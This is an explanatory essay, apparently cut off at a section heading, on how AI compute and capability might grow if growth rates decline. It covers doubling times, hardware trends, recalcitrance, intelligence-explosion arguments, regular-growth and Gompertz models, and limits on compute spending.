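# Sub-exponential Growth in AI: What Happens to Hardware, Capability and the Singularity When Growth Rates Decline

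## Growth rates, hardware and recalcitrance: the basic ideas

Sub-exponential growth is growth at a proportional rate that falls towards zero. The idea matters in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because of computing power. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and most forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that the computing power behind AI systems will keep growing exponentially.

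That assumption may fail. AI systems may also become harder to improve as they get better. If both things happen, AI capability might stall, or it might keep rising for a very long time at a falling rate. Telling these outcomes apart requires careful definitions, because "growth", "slowing" and "hardware" can each mean several different things.

### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity, written g, is its proportional increase per unit of time. A computing cluster that expands from 100 units to 160 in a year grows at 60 per cent a year. If g stays constant, growth is exponential, and the quantity takes the same time to double whatever its size. With yearly compounding, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is about 18 months for 60 per cent growth. The cluster would grow from 100 units to about 200 after a year and a half and about 400 after three years. If the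 rate compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes this relative growth from absolute growth, which is the difference between one year and the next. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, and a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. Exponential growth therefore speeds up in absolute terms but stays constant in relative terms. A lot of disagreement about whether AI progress is "accelerating" comes from people using different measures. Here, "growth rate" always means relative growth.

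Describing growth as exponential conveys very little without the rate. At 2 per cent a year, as Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years; with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. Even fast exponential growth does not guarantee an upheaval. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), computing power grew at about 60 per cent a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold gain, without fundamentally changing the nature of human existence. That conclusion is debatable, but the arithmetic is sound.

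### Three things that "slowing" can mean

Suppose computing power has been doubling every year, stands at 100 units, and then grows by only 20 per cent the next year. Observers would agree that growth has slowed, but they could still expect very different futures.

Growth may have slowed to a lower constant rate, such as 20 per cent a year, in which case it is still exponential. It may instead have become sub-exponential with no upper limit on the quantity, for instance because the world now adds a fixed 20 units every year. Or the quantity may be approaching a ceiling, for instance by closing a tenth of the remaining gap to 300 units each year.

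| Years after the slowdown | Slower exponential (20% a year) | No ceiling, but a falling rate (20 units a year) | Ceiling at 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 140 | 138 |
| 10 | 619 | 300 | 230 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 500 | 276 |
| 50 | about 910,000 | 1,100 | 299 |

In the middle column the growth rate is 20 per cent in the first year, about 7 per cent in the tenth and under 2 per cent in the fiftieth. The rate approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. It reaches a million units after about 50,000 years, compared with 51 years for the slower exponential. In growth towards a ceiling the rate also falls towards zero, but the total never exceeds the ceiling, which here is 300.

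A growth rate can keep falling forever without growth reaching a ceiling, as an example from physics shows. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that a civilisation spreading through space no faster than light could expand its computing power at most in proportion to the cube of elapsed time. He concluded that exponential growth must eventually end, barring new physics. Nearer obstacles may matter more long before then.

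After two years the three paths in the table stand at 144, 140 and 138, and real measurements are rarely good enough to separate such numbers. This makes it hard to predict future growth from recent data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, reported in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. If the rate now stays at 2.5, growth is still exponential and very fast, though slower than before. Epoch AI found some evidence of further deceleration since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Growth has therefore slowed, but it is not yet clear whether it is now exponential at a lower rate or sub-exponential.

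Growth can also slow after accelerating for a long time. Thorstad notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. He cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### What "hardware growth" covers

At least four quantities go by the name of hardware growth, and they do not move together.

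The oldest is transistor density, the number of transistors that manufacturers can fit into a given area of chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that it was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. This is the original Moore's law. Thorstad gives 3,500 transistors in the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion in those of 2022, or one doubling every two years. A chip's speed depends on its design as well as its transistor density. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the performance of a single AI chip has grown by 36 per cent a year. Part of that gain came from designing chips specially for AI work.

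Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines computation per dollar as the calculations per second that a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of chip for training AI. The measure uses a chip's theoretical peak speed, not its speed on real workloads. In 1998, Bostrom proposed restating Moore's law in terms of computing power per dollar, since engineers might find ways to raise it without shrinking transistors. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar rose about 49 per cent a year for the AI chips that customers bought, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

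A third quantity is the total stock of AI computing power in the world, which depends on both how much people spend and how much computation each dollar buys. If the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold, then spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold, because 1.49 × 1.68 ≈ 2.5. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same purchases, so the split is approximate. Growth in sales of computing power can therefore slow even if computation per dollar keeps growing at the same rate. If spending levelled off tomorrow, sales of computing power would still grow at 49 per cent a year. If computation per dollar levelled off too, sales would be the same every year, and the stock would grow by the same amount each year.

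Growth in the stock also lags behind growth in sales. If yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and then 37.5 units, their growth falls from sixfold to 2.5-fold. The accumulated stock, if nothing wears out, is 1, 7, 22 and then 59.5 units. It grows sevenfold, then about 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, and only gradually settles towards 2.5-fold. Headlines can therefore mislead. In January 2026 Epoch AI gave a doubling time of seven months for global AI computing capacity, and in October it gave nine months for *new* capacity. These figures shouldn't be compared directly, because the first is for the total stock and the second is for additions to it.

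The last quantity is the compute in the largest training run, which is the closest of these measures to what the most capable AI system can do. It depends on how many chips a single developer can devote to one job, how fast they are, how fully the job uses them and how long it lasts. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if its share of the total rises. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the record for one data centre at seven months since August 2024. But a developer's share can't rise forever. A firm that held a tenth of the world's compute and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grew threefold would own all of it in eight years, and could then grow no faster than the world's stock.

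### Improvement, research input and recalcitrance

Computing power matters here only because of its effects on AI capability. Miles Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) lists several such effects. Faster hardware lets a given algorithm perform better or finish the same task sooner. Software that spreads work over many machines lets developers use more hardware. More hardware also lets researchers run more experiments in the same time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage concludes that a model of AI progress should treat hardware as a separate, uncertain variable.

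A simple way to put hardware and difficulty into one picture comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014):

speed of improvement = research input / recalcitrance

Research input, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by quality: researchers, AI labour and the compute for experiments. Recalcitrance is the effort that one further unit of improvement takes. Let capability stand at 100 points, let the research input be 100 units of effort a year and let each point cost 10 units. The system then gains 10 points in the first year. If the input doubles in the second year and nothing else changes, it gains 200 / 10 = 20 points. Now weaken the assumptions:

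- The input grows by only half: 150 / 10 = 15 points.
- The input doubles, but recalcitrance rises from 10 to 16: 200 / 16 = 12.5 points.
- Both happen: 150 / 16 ≈ 9.4 points.

With either change alone, the second year still brings more improvement than the first, but with both it brings less. In general, yearly gains increase when research input grows faster than recalcitrance and shrink when it grows more slowly. The system still improves when gains shrink, and in the worst case it ends the second year at about 119 points. To keep growing at 10 per cent, it would have needed to gain 11 points that year, from its new level of 110, and more each year after that.

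Whether recalcitrance is constant or rising can depend on the unit of improvement. If each point takes 10 units of effort, going from 100 to 200 points takes 1,000 units and going from 200 to 400 takes 2,000. Recalcitrance is therefore constant when improvement is measured in points, but has doubled when it is measured in doublings.

A more basic criticism is that the relation is empty. An online post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, says that *Superintelligence* appears to define optimisation power only through the rate of change and recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book, also describes the relation as true by definition. The criticism is fair, and it means that no experiment could refute the relation. But the relation becomes informative once someone measures effort and results separately. For example, a study that Thorstad cites found that research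 productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law held. If progress is counted in doublings, recalcitrance rose about eighteen-fold, and the industry kept its pace only by raising its research effort to match. Whether AI research has followed the same course is in dispute.

Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only", according to *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of his book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He granted that intelligence is not really a single number, and that recalcitrance could not stay constant as a system approached the physical limits of computation.

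The two causes of slowing can also reinforce each other. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) described, without endorsing, a scenario he called the "intelligence fizzle". In it, recalcitrance is so high that faster chips accomplish little more than their predecessors, so Intel has no commercial reason to pay for new factories, and Moore's law breaks down.

### Why forecasters relied on exponential hardware

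The idea that AI might improve itself goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good (1966). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many authors date to 1965, he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that the argument also requires each machine to actually do what it is capable of. Even then, Good's reasoning implies only a sequence of ever better machines. Each step could take days or centuries, and the improvements could get smaller.

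Exponential growth in hardware seemed to provide a timetable for the singularity. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Yudkowsky more briefly in 1996, argued that this growth would accelerate once human-level AI systems designed the computers. They assumed that computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work. The first doubling would take two calendar years, but faster computers would make the designers faster, so the next would take one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time speed would have passed every finite value. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of Good's argument, since a machine can become faster without becoming cleverer.

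The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the last, the designers' increasing speed would only offset the extra work, so every doubling would take two calendar years and growth would be exponential. If each took three times as much, successive doublings would take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, and growth would be sub-exponential even with machines doing all the research.

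Some writers also used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran 1.5 trillion operations a second. His upper estimate of the brain's capacity was 10¹⁷ operations a second, 16 doublings away. He calculated that computers would reach it in about 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months and in 2024 if it doubled every 18. If the first doubling had instead taken one year, the second two, the third three and so on, reaching it would have taken 136 years. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Chalmers doubted the method because he saw software as the bigger obstacle, and Yudkowsky later dropped his own argument from hardware trends.

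Two questions remain. The first is what path AI capability follows if computing power grows ever more slowly while recalcitrance rises, and how far AI systems that do research can alter that path. The second is whether such a path would still count as a singularity. Some authors reserve that word for growth to infinity in a finite time, while others use it for any intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

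## The shapes that slowing growth can take

Sub-exponential paths that start with the same growth rate g can end up very far apart, depending on how quickly g falls. One may pass a million after about a century, another only after more than a million years, and a third may never reach it.

### Regular growth

Economists have tended to work with two long-run cases, exponential growth and stagnation. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, object that this leaves out everything in between. Their objection came from a widely used class of models in which income per person can keep growing exponentially only if the population does too. Population growth must end, so in these models the growth rate of income eventually falls to zero. At least one economist had concluded that development would then stop, but Groth and colleagues showed that income can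 rise without limit while its growth rate approaches zero.

They proposed that the growth rate g declines at a proportional rate that is itself proportional to g. If the constant of proportionality is d, then g falls at the rate d times g squared, so its decline slows as g gets smaller. They named d the damping coefficient and the resulting paths "regular growth". If d is 0.2 and g is 50 per cent a year, g is falling at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or five percentage points a year. Once g is down to 10 per cent, it is falling by only 0.2 percentage points a year.

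The formula for the path follows in four steps.

1. Consider 1/g instead of g. If g falls at the rate d·g², then 1/g rises at the constant rate d.
2. Starting from an initial growth rate g0, this gives 1/g = 1/g0 + d·t, or g = g0 / (1 + d·g0·t).
3. Adding up the growth rate from time 0 to time t gives the logarithm of the total increase: ln(x/x0) = (1/d) · ln(1 + d·g0·t).
4. Taking exponentials of both sides gives x(t) = x0 · (1 + d·g0·t)^(1/d).

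Under regular growth, the doubling time at the current pace, ln 2 / g, lengthens by the same amount every year. That amount is about seven weeks when d = 0.2 and more than eight months when d = 1.

After a long time, the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters, and x grows roughly as time to the power 1/d. A few values of d show how much this growth can vary.

| Damping coefficient d | Long-run path |
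|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential |
| 0.2 | Fifth power of time |
| 0.5 | Square of time |
| 1 | Straight line |
| 2 | Square root of time |
| Infinite | No growth at all |

When d is above 1, each year adds less than the year before, but the total still grows without limit. A negative d would produce faster-than-exponential growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Groth and colleagues think this could describe at most a temporary phase.

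The same family can also be written as an equation for how fast x increases. Raising the formula to the power d shows that x^d rises in a straight line, which is equivalent to x increasing at the rate k·x^(1−d), where k is a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, starts from this equation, writing r for 1 − d. Growth is exponential when r = 1, quadratic in time when r = ½, and linear when r = 0.

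In this form the growth rate depends on the size of x. Every doubling of x multiplies g by 2^(−d), so with d = 0.2 each doubling cuts the growth rate by 13 per cent and the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer. The earlier example of the computer designers, whose successive doublings took 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, was a case of regular growth. Each doubling took 1.5 times as long as the one before, so d was about 0.58.

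Growth could slow because x is getting larger or because time is passing, and a smooth record of x is consistent with both explanations. A sudden change in x would distinguish them. Suppose a windfall doubles x. The growth rate drops at once if size causes the slowing, but if time causes it, the rate keeps declining on its earlier schedule while x grows from a higher level.

Regular growth doesn't include every sub-exponential path. The path described earlier, whose successive doublings took one, two, three years and so on, eventually overtakes regular growth with any d above zero. Groth and colleagues conjecture that no other family with a single added parameter fills the whole range between exponential growth and stagnation. They haven't proved this, and they expect some real problems to need a second parameter.

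The formula also can't be extended indefinitely into the past. With d = 0.2 and an initial doubling time of one year, x would have been zero about seven years before the start. Groth and colleagues accept this, on the grounds that a pattern of growth may hold only for a particular historical period.

They also fitted the formula to income per person in several rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, which was growing at 2.3 per cent a year in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, which was growing at 12.4 per cent. The formula implies growth fifty years later of about 1.9 per cent in the United Kingdom and 1.3 per cent in Germany. They call the fit remarkable but don't claim that it is better than the alternative explanation, that these economies were settling into steady exponential growth. That explanation is plausible for Germany,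 which was rebuilding after the war.

### Growth that ends at a ceiling

No path in the regular family with a finite d ever reaches a ceiling. The best-known curve that has one is the logistic, or S-curve. Its growth rate depends on how much of the ceiling K remains unused:

g = r · (1 − x/K)

While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential at the rate r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how a limiting effect, such as overcrowding, starts out very small and later dominates. The early part of the curve therefore shows little sign of the slowdown. A logistic curve that starts at 1, initially doubles in a year and has a ceiling of 1,024 reaches 31 after five years, while an exponential reaches 32. After ten years it stands at 514, about half the exponential's 1,024, and after twenty it has practically stopped growing.

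The Gompertz curve, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, slows from the outset. Its growth rate itself decays exponentially:

g = g0 · e^(−kt)

A Gompertz curve has a ceiling of x0 · e^(g0/k), where x0 is the starting level, g0 is the initial growth rate and k is the rate at which growth decays. In absolute terms, it rises fastest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling, while a logistic curve rises fastest at 50 per cent. Before those points, yearly gains can keep getting larger even though the growth rate is already falling.

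Whether x has a ceiling depends on the sum of g over all future time. Because x(t) equals x0 times e raised to the sum of g so far, x rises without limit if the total is infinite. If the total is a finite number G, x can never exceed x0 · e^G.

For regular growth, the sum up to time t is (1/d) · ln(1 + d·g0·t). It increases ever more slowly but eventually passes every finite value, so the quantity has no ceiling. For the Gompertz curve, the sum approaches g0/k, so the quantity has a ceiling. Dividing the total sum, G, by ln 2 gives the number of doublings the quantity could ever complete. More generally, there is no ceiling if the doubling time at the current pace never lengthens by more than some fixed amount a year.

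The test is exact, but its answer may have little practical importance. For example, two quantities could both start growing at 69 per cent a year, with the first growth rate falling as 1/(1 + t) and the second as 1/(1 + t)^1.1, where t is in years. Only the second rate has a finite sum over time, which limits that quantity to 1,024 times its starting level. After a thousand years, the quantity without a ceiling has reached 120 times its starting level, compared with 32 times for the other. For planning over decades, the speed of the slowdown matters more here than whether a ceiling exists.

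### Five paths from the same start

Each path in the example below starts at 1 with a growth rate of ln 2, or about 69 per cent a year with continuous compounding. At that rate the quantity would double in a year. The paths differ only in what happens to the rate afterwards.

| Path | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (d = 0) | 32 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | None |
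| Slower exponential: rate halves after year 5 | 32 | 181 | 5,800 | 190 million | None |
| Regular growth with d = 0.2 | 14 | 77 | 760 | 31,400 | None |
| Gompertz: rate decays by 10% a year | 15 | 80 | 400 | 977 | 1,024 |
| Straight line (d = 1) | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15 | 36 | None |

If the growth rate halves after year 5, growth is still exponential, but the level in year 20 is 180 times lower than it would have been without the slowdown. This path takes until year 35 to reach the level the original exponential reaches in year 20. Regular growth with d = 0.2 takes 108 years to reach that level, linear growth takes about 1.5 million years, and the Gompertz path never reaches it.

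Of the two paths that reach 760 and 400, only the second, the Gompertz path, has a ceiling, but they are hard to tell apart early on. They stay within 11 per cent of each other for the first twelve years, and the Gompertz path is ahead for more than ten of those. Even in year 10 their growth rates are similar, at 29 per cent for regular growth and 25 per cent for the Gompertz path. The size of the yearly gains would not alert an observer either, because the Gompertz path's absolute gains keep increasing until year 19. By year 20 regular growth has almost twice the total, and by year 50 it has 32 times as much.

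Plotting 1/g against time distinguishes the regular and Gompertz paths better than plotting the totals. On the regular path, 1/g rises in a straight line from 1.4 at the start to 3.4 in year 10 and 5.4 in year 20. On the Gompertz path, it curves upwards from 1.4 to 3.9 in year 10 and 10.7 in year 20. However, growth rates are calculated from differences between measurements, so errors that are small compared with the total can be large compared with the growth rate. An observer with ten years of imperfect data would still struggle to tell the two paths apart.

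### Productivity: exponential or a straight line?

Economists face a similar problem with total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Growth theorists have treated its growth as exponential since the 1950s, but Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that it is linear.

Philippon finds that US productivity has risen by about 0.025 a year since 1947, with the 1947 level set to 1. This yearly increase amounted to 2.5 per cent growth at first, 1.25 per cent after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1 per cent after sixty years. In the terms used above, this is regular growth with d = 1. On Philippon's account, the productivity slowdown in rich countries needs no special cause, though economists have long looked for one.

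His simplest evidence comes from forecasting. He fitted both models to the years from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict productivity up to 2019. The exponential forecast was well above the actual figures, while the straight line stayed close to them. He then made rolling forecasts from a series of dates, each using only the data up to its starting date. Twenty years ahead, the straight line's typical error was about 7 per cent of average productivity, compared with 11 per cent for the exponential.

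A straight line could beat an exponential by luck. To check how likely this was, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential, with random shocks like those in the US data. In about 2 per cent of them, the straight line won by as wide a margin as it did in reality. Among the histories that happened to include a slowdown, it did so in about 4 per cent.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the comparison with a Bayesian method, which gives each model a prior probability and revises it as the data arrive. The prior for exponential growth was 90 per cent, but by the end of the US series, which starts in 1890, almost all the probability had moved to the straight line. In the paper's table of forecast errors, the straight line does better in 22 of 23 countries. The exception in the table is Greece, although the text names Ireland. The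 evidence for China was ambiguous.

The main objection is that the evidence for a straight line depends largely on how the fluctuations around the trend are modelled. An online analysis, *Report likelihood ratios*, found that the US data since 1954 were about 50 times more probable under a basic straight-line model than under a basic exponential one. But the percentage fluctuations in productivity growth had been shrinking since 1954. The basic straight-line model reproduces this, because shocks of a fixed absolute size become smaller in percentage terms as productivity rises, while the basic exponential model can't. When the analysis let the size of the fluctuations change over time in both models, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would then give the straight line a probability of only 61 per cent.

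Jones and colleagues later let the size of the shocks change at up to three dates in both models, and the straight line still outperformed the exponential by the end of the data. They also compared point forecasts, which don't use the models' assumptions about fluctuations. At ten years, the straight line's mean squared error was less than half the exponential's. These results answer part of the objection, but they don't overturn the weak ratio for the period since 1954, because the data run from 1890 and the modeled shocks change in steps.

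No single straight line fits productivity over several centuries. Even Philippon's linear model needs the yearly step to increase around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones and colleagues estimate that in the United States the step rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with productivity in 1890 set to 1. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for recent decades but objects that the model doesn't explain when such breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon suggests that breaks might occur at random, with a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance each year. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over a long enough period. *Report likelihood ratios* fitted linear and exponential models to centuries of British data, with the same number of breaks in each, and found that the exponential did far better. Its author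 warned that the software might have missed the best fit, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The measure itself is also open to some doubt. Economists don't observe total factor productivity directly; they calculate it as what remains of output growth after accounting for labour and capital. Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022) questions whether this remainder means much, since a lot of innovation arrives inside new equipment and may count as investment. It also points out that Philippon's model fits productivity better than it fits gross domestic product, which looked exponential in advanced economies until recently. The model partly allows for this, because when productivity rises in a straight line, firms also accumulate more capital per worker, and output per hour curves upward.

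Growth could also follow a curve between the two models. A commenter on *Report likelihood ratios* asked why the alternative to an exponential should be a straight line and not a polynomial in between. Regular growth with d between 0 and 1 covers that range. Jones and colleagues concede that they can reject the strong upward curve of exponential growth but not every weaker one. Their 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research version describes US growth more cautiously as "conditionally additive".

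If productivity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, with d = 0.5, it eventually rises with the square of time. For sixty years this path stays within about 4 per cent of Philippon's straight line, whose growth rate starts at 2.5 per cent. After two hundred years, productivity is 9 on this path and 6 on the straight line.

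## Why hardware growth may slow

Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models. Training compute grew because chips delivered more computation per dollar, developers spent more, and training runs may have used a larger share of the computing power developers bought. These factors have different limits, so compute growth could slow in several stages.

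### Adding up the growth rates

For a single training run,

compute = computation per dollar × yearly spending on compute × share of chips used × length of run in years

A developer that gives a quarter of its chips to one run for four months uses a twelfth of its compute for the year.

When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates in doublings a year add. Fivefold annual growth is 2.3 doublings a year. Computation per dollar grows at 49 per cent a year, which contributes almost 0.6 doublings. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Publications* page put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, or 1.6 and 2.0 doublings. For OpenAI this leaves a little under 0.2 doublings, or about 12 per cent a year, for growth in the share of chips and the length of runs. For Anthropic it leaves nothing, because spending and cheaper computation add up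 to 2.6 doublings.

The remainder is very uncertain because the fivefold trend covers a longer period than the spending figures and has a confidence interval wide enough for the remainder to be zero. Epoch AI names longer training runs as one cause of growth but gives no rate for them.

The table repeats the sum as the factors reach their limits, using OpenAI's rate of spending growth and assuming that the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year.

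| Stage | Growth in training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All factors grow at recent rates | 5-fold a year | 5 months |
| Share of chips and length of runs stop rising | 4.5-fold | 5½ months |
| The developer's spending grows only as fast as world spending on AI chips (1.7-fold) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Spending grows only as fast as the world economy | 1.5-fold | 19 months |
| Computation per dollar stops improving | 1.03-fold | 23 years |

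Each limit removes only one contribution to growth. Growth is still exponential in every row, so successive limits produce slower exponentials. Growth becomes sub-exponential only if the rates of all the remaining factors fall towards zero.

The share of chips and the length of runs both have ceilings. Nesov's forecast, discussed later, assumes runs of 3.5 months, which could grow at most 3.4-fold before they lasted a full year. The share can still rise, because final training runs take a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that by raising this share, developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew only 2.2-fold a year. The share would then have to rise about 2.3-fold a year, so a developer that started at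 20 per cent would reach 100 per cent in two years.

### Computation per dollar

Growth averaged 49 per cent a year, but it was uneven. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar rose at only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. One or two years of data can therefore look like a stall or an acceleration, depending on where they start.

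Part of the long-run gain comes from shrinking transistors, which can't continue indefinitely. Neighbouring transistors on leading chips are roughly 50 nanometres apart, and the repeating pattern in a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide. If manufacturers doubled the density of a flat chip every two years, the distance between transistors would fall to that width in about 26 years. A transistor needs many atoms to work, so the shrinking has to end well before then. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers, but the layers are harder to cool.

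The energy used per operation matters as much, because it determines how much computing a given power supply can support. OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled their power use each year in 2024 and 2025, while their computing power roughly quadrupled. Computation per watt therefore rose by about a third a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculated the computing power from OpenAI's power capacity and the specifications of Nvidia's chips, so this increase isn't an independent measurement.

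Physics leaves a lot of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips with the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so at that power each operation takes roughly 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If an operation has to erase a thousand bits, which is only a guess, chips could become about 100,000 times more efficient. That would take about forty years if efficiency improved by a third each year, though engineers may well run out of practical improvements sooner.

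Some of the possible gain in computation per dollar would come from lower profit margins rather than physical improvements in chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin and make computation cheaper, but this would be a one-time gain.

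### Spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year. Some of this spending is not on AI, but other companies are also building AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in May that global capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output.

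If spending kept growing from that level at the recent rate of 70 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in under nine. The growth rate must therefore fall within the decade, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Together, the companies already spend more than they earn from operations. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its own spending. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion in cash left after capital spending in the third quarter a year earlier, but were $45.2 billion short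 in 2026.

Lenders have so far been willing to fill such gaps. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But larger companies guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for them. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 per cent on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the guaranteed debt for repayment. Guarantors can back only a limited amount of debt, so borrowing can only postpone the financial limit on compute growth.

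Revenue could raise the limit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Growth may have slowed during the year, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The article also calculates that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. It does not forecast this, but concludes that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

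OpenAI's plans imply a modest slowdown in the growth of its data centre capacity. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025. OpenAI's spending shows no such slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

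Developers' share of the world's AI compute could also reach its limit within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates a 20 per cent share would become about 80 per cent within five years. After that, developers' compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's did too. With computation per dollar rising 49 per cent a year, world spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually, for example from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

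Forecasts for 2027 show spending growing more slowly, but not falling. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is about 60 per cent more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, or less if the bank counts additional companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend more than $300 billion, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reported. Investors are more doubtful. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

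### Power, memory and chips

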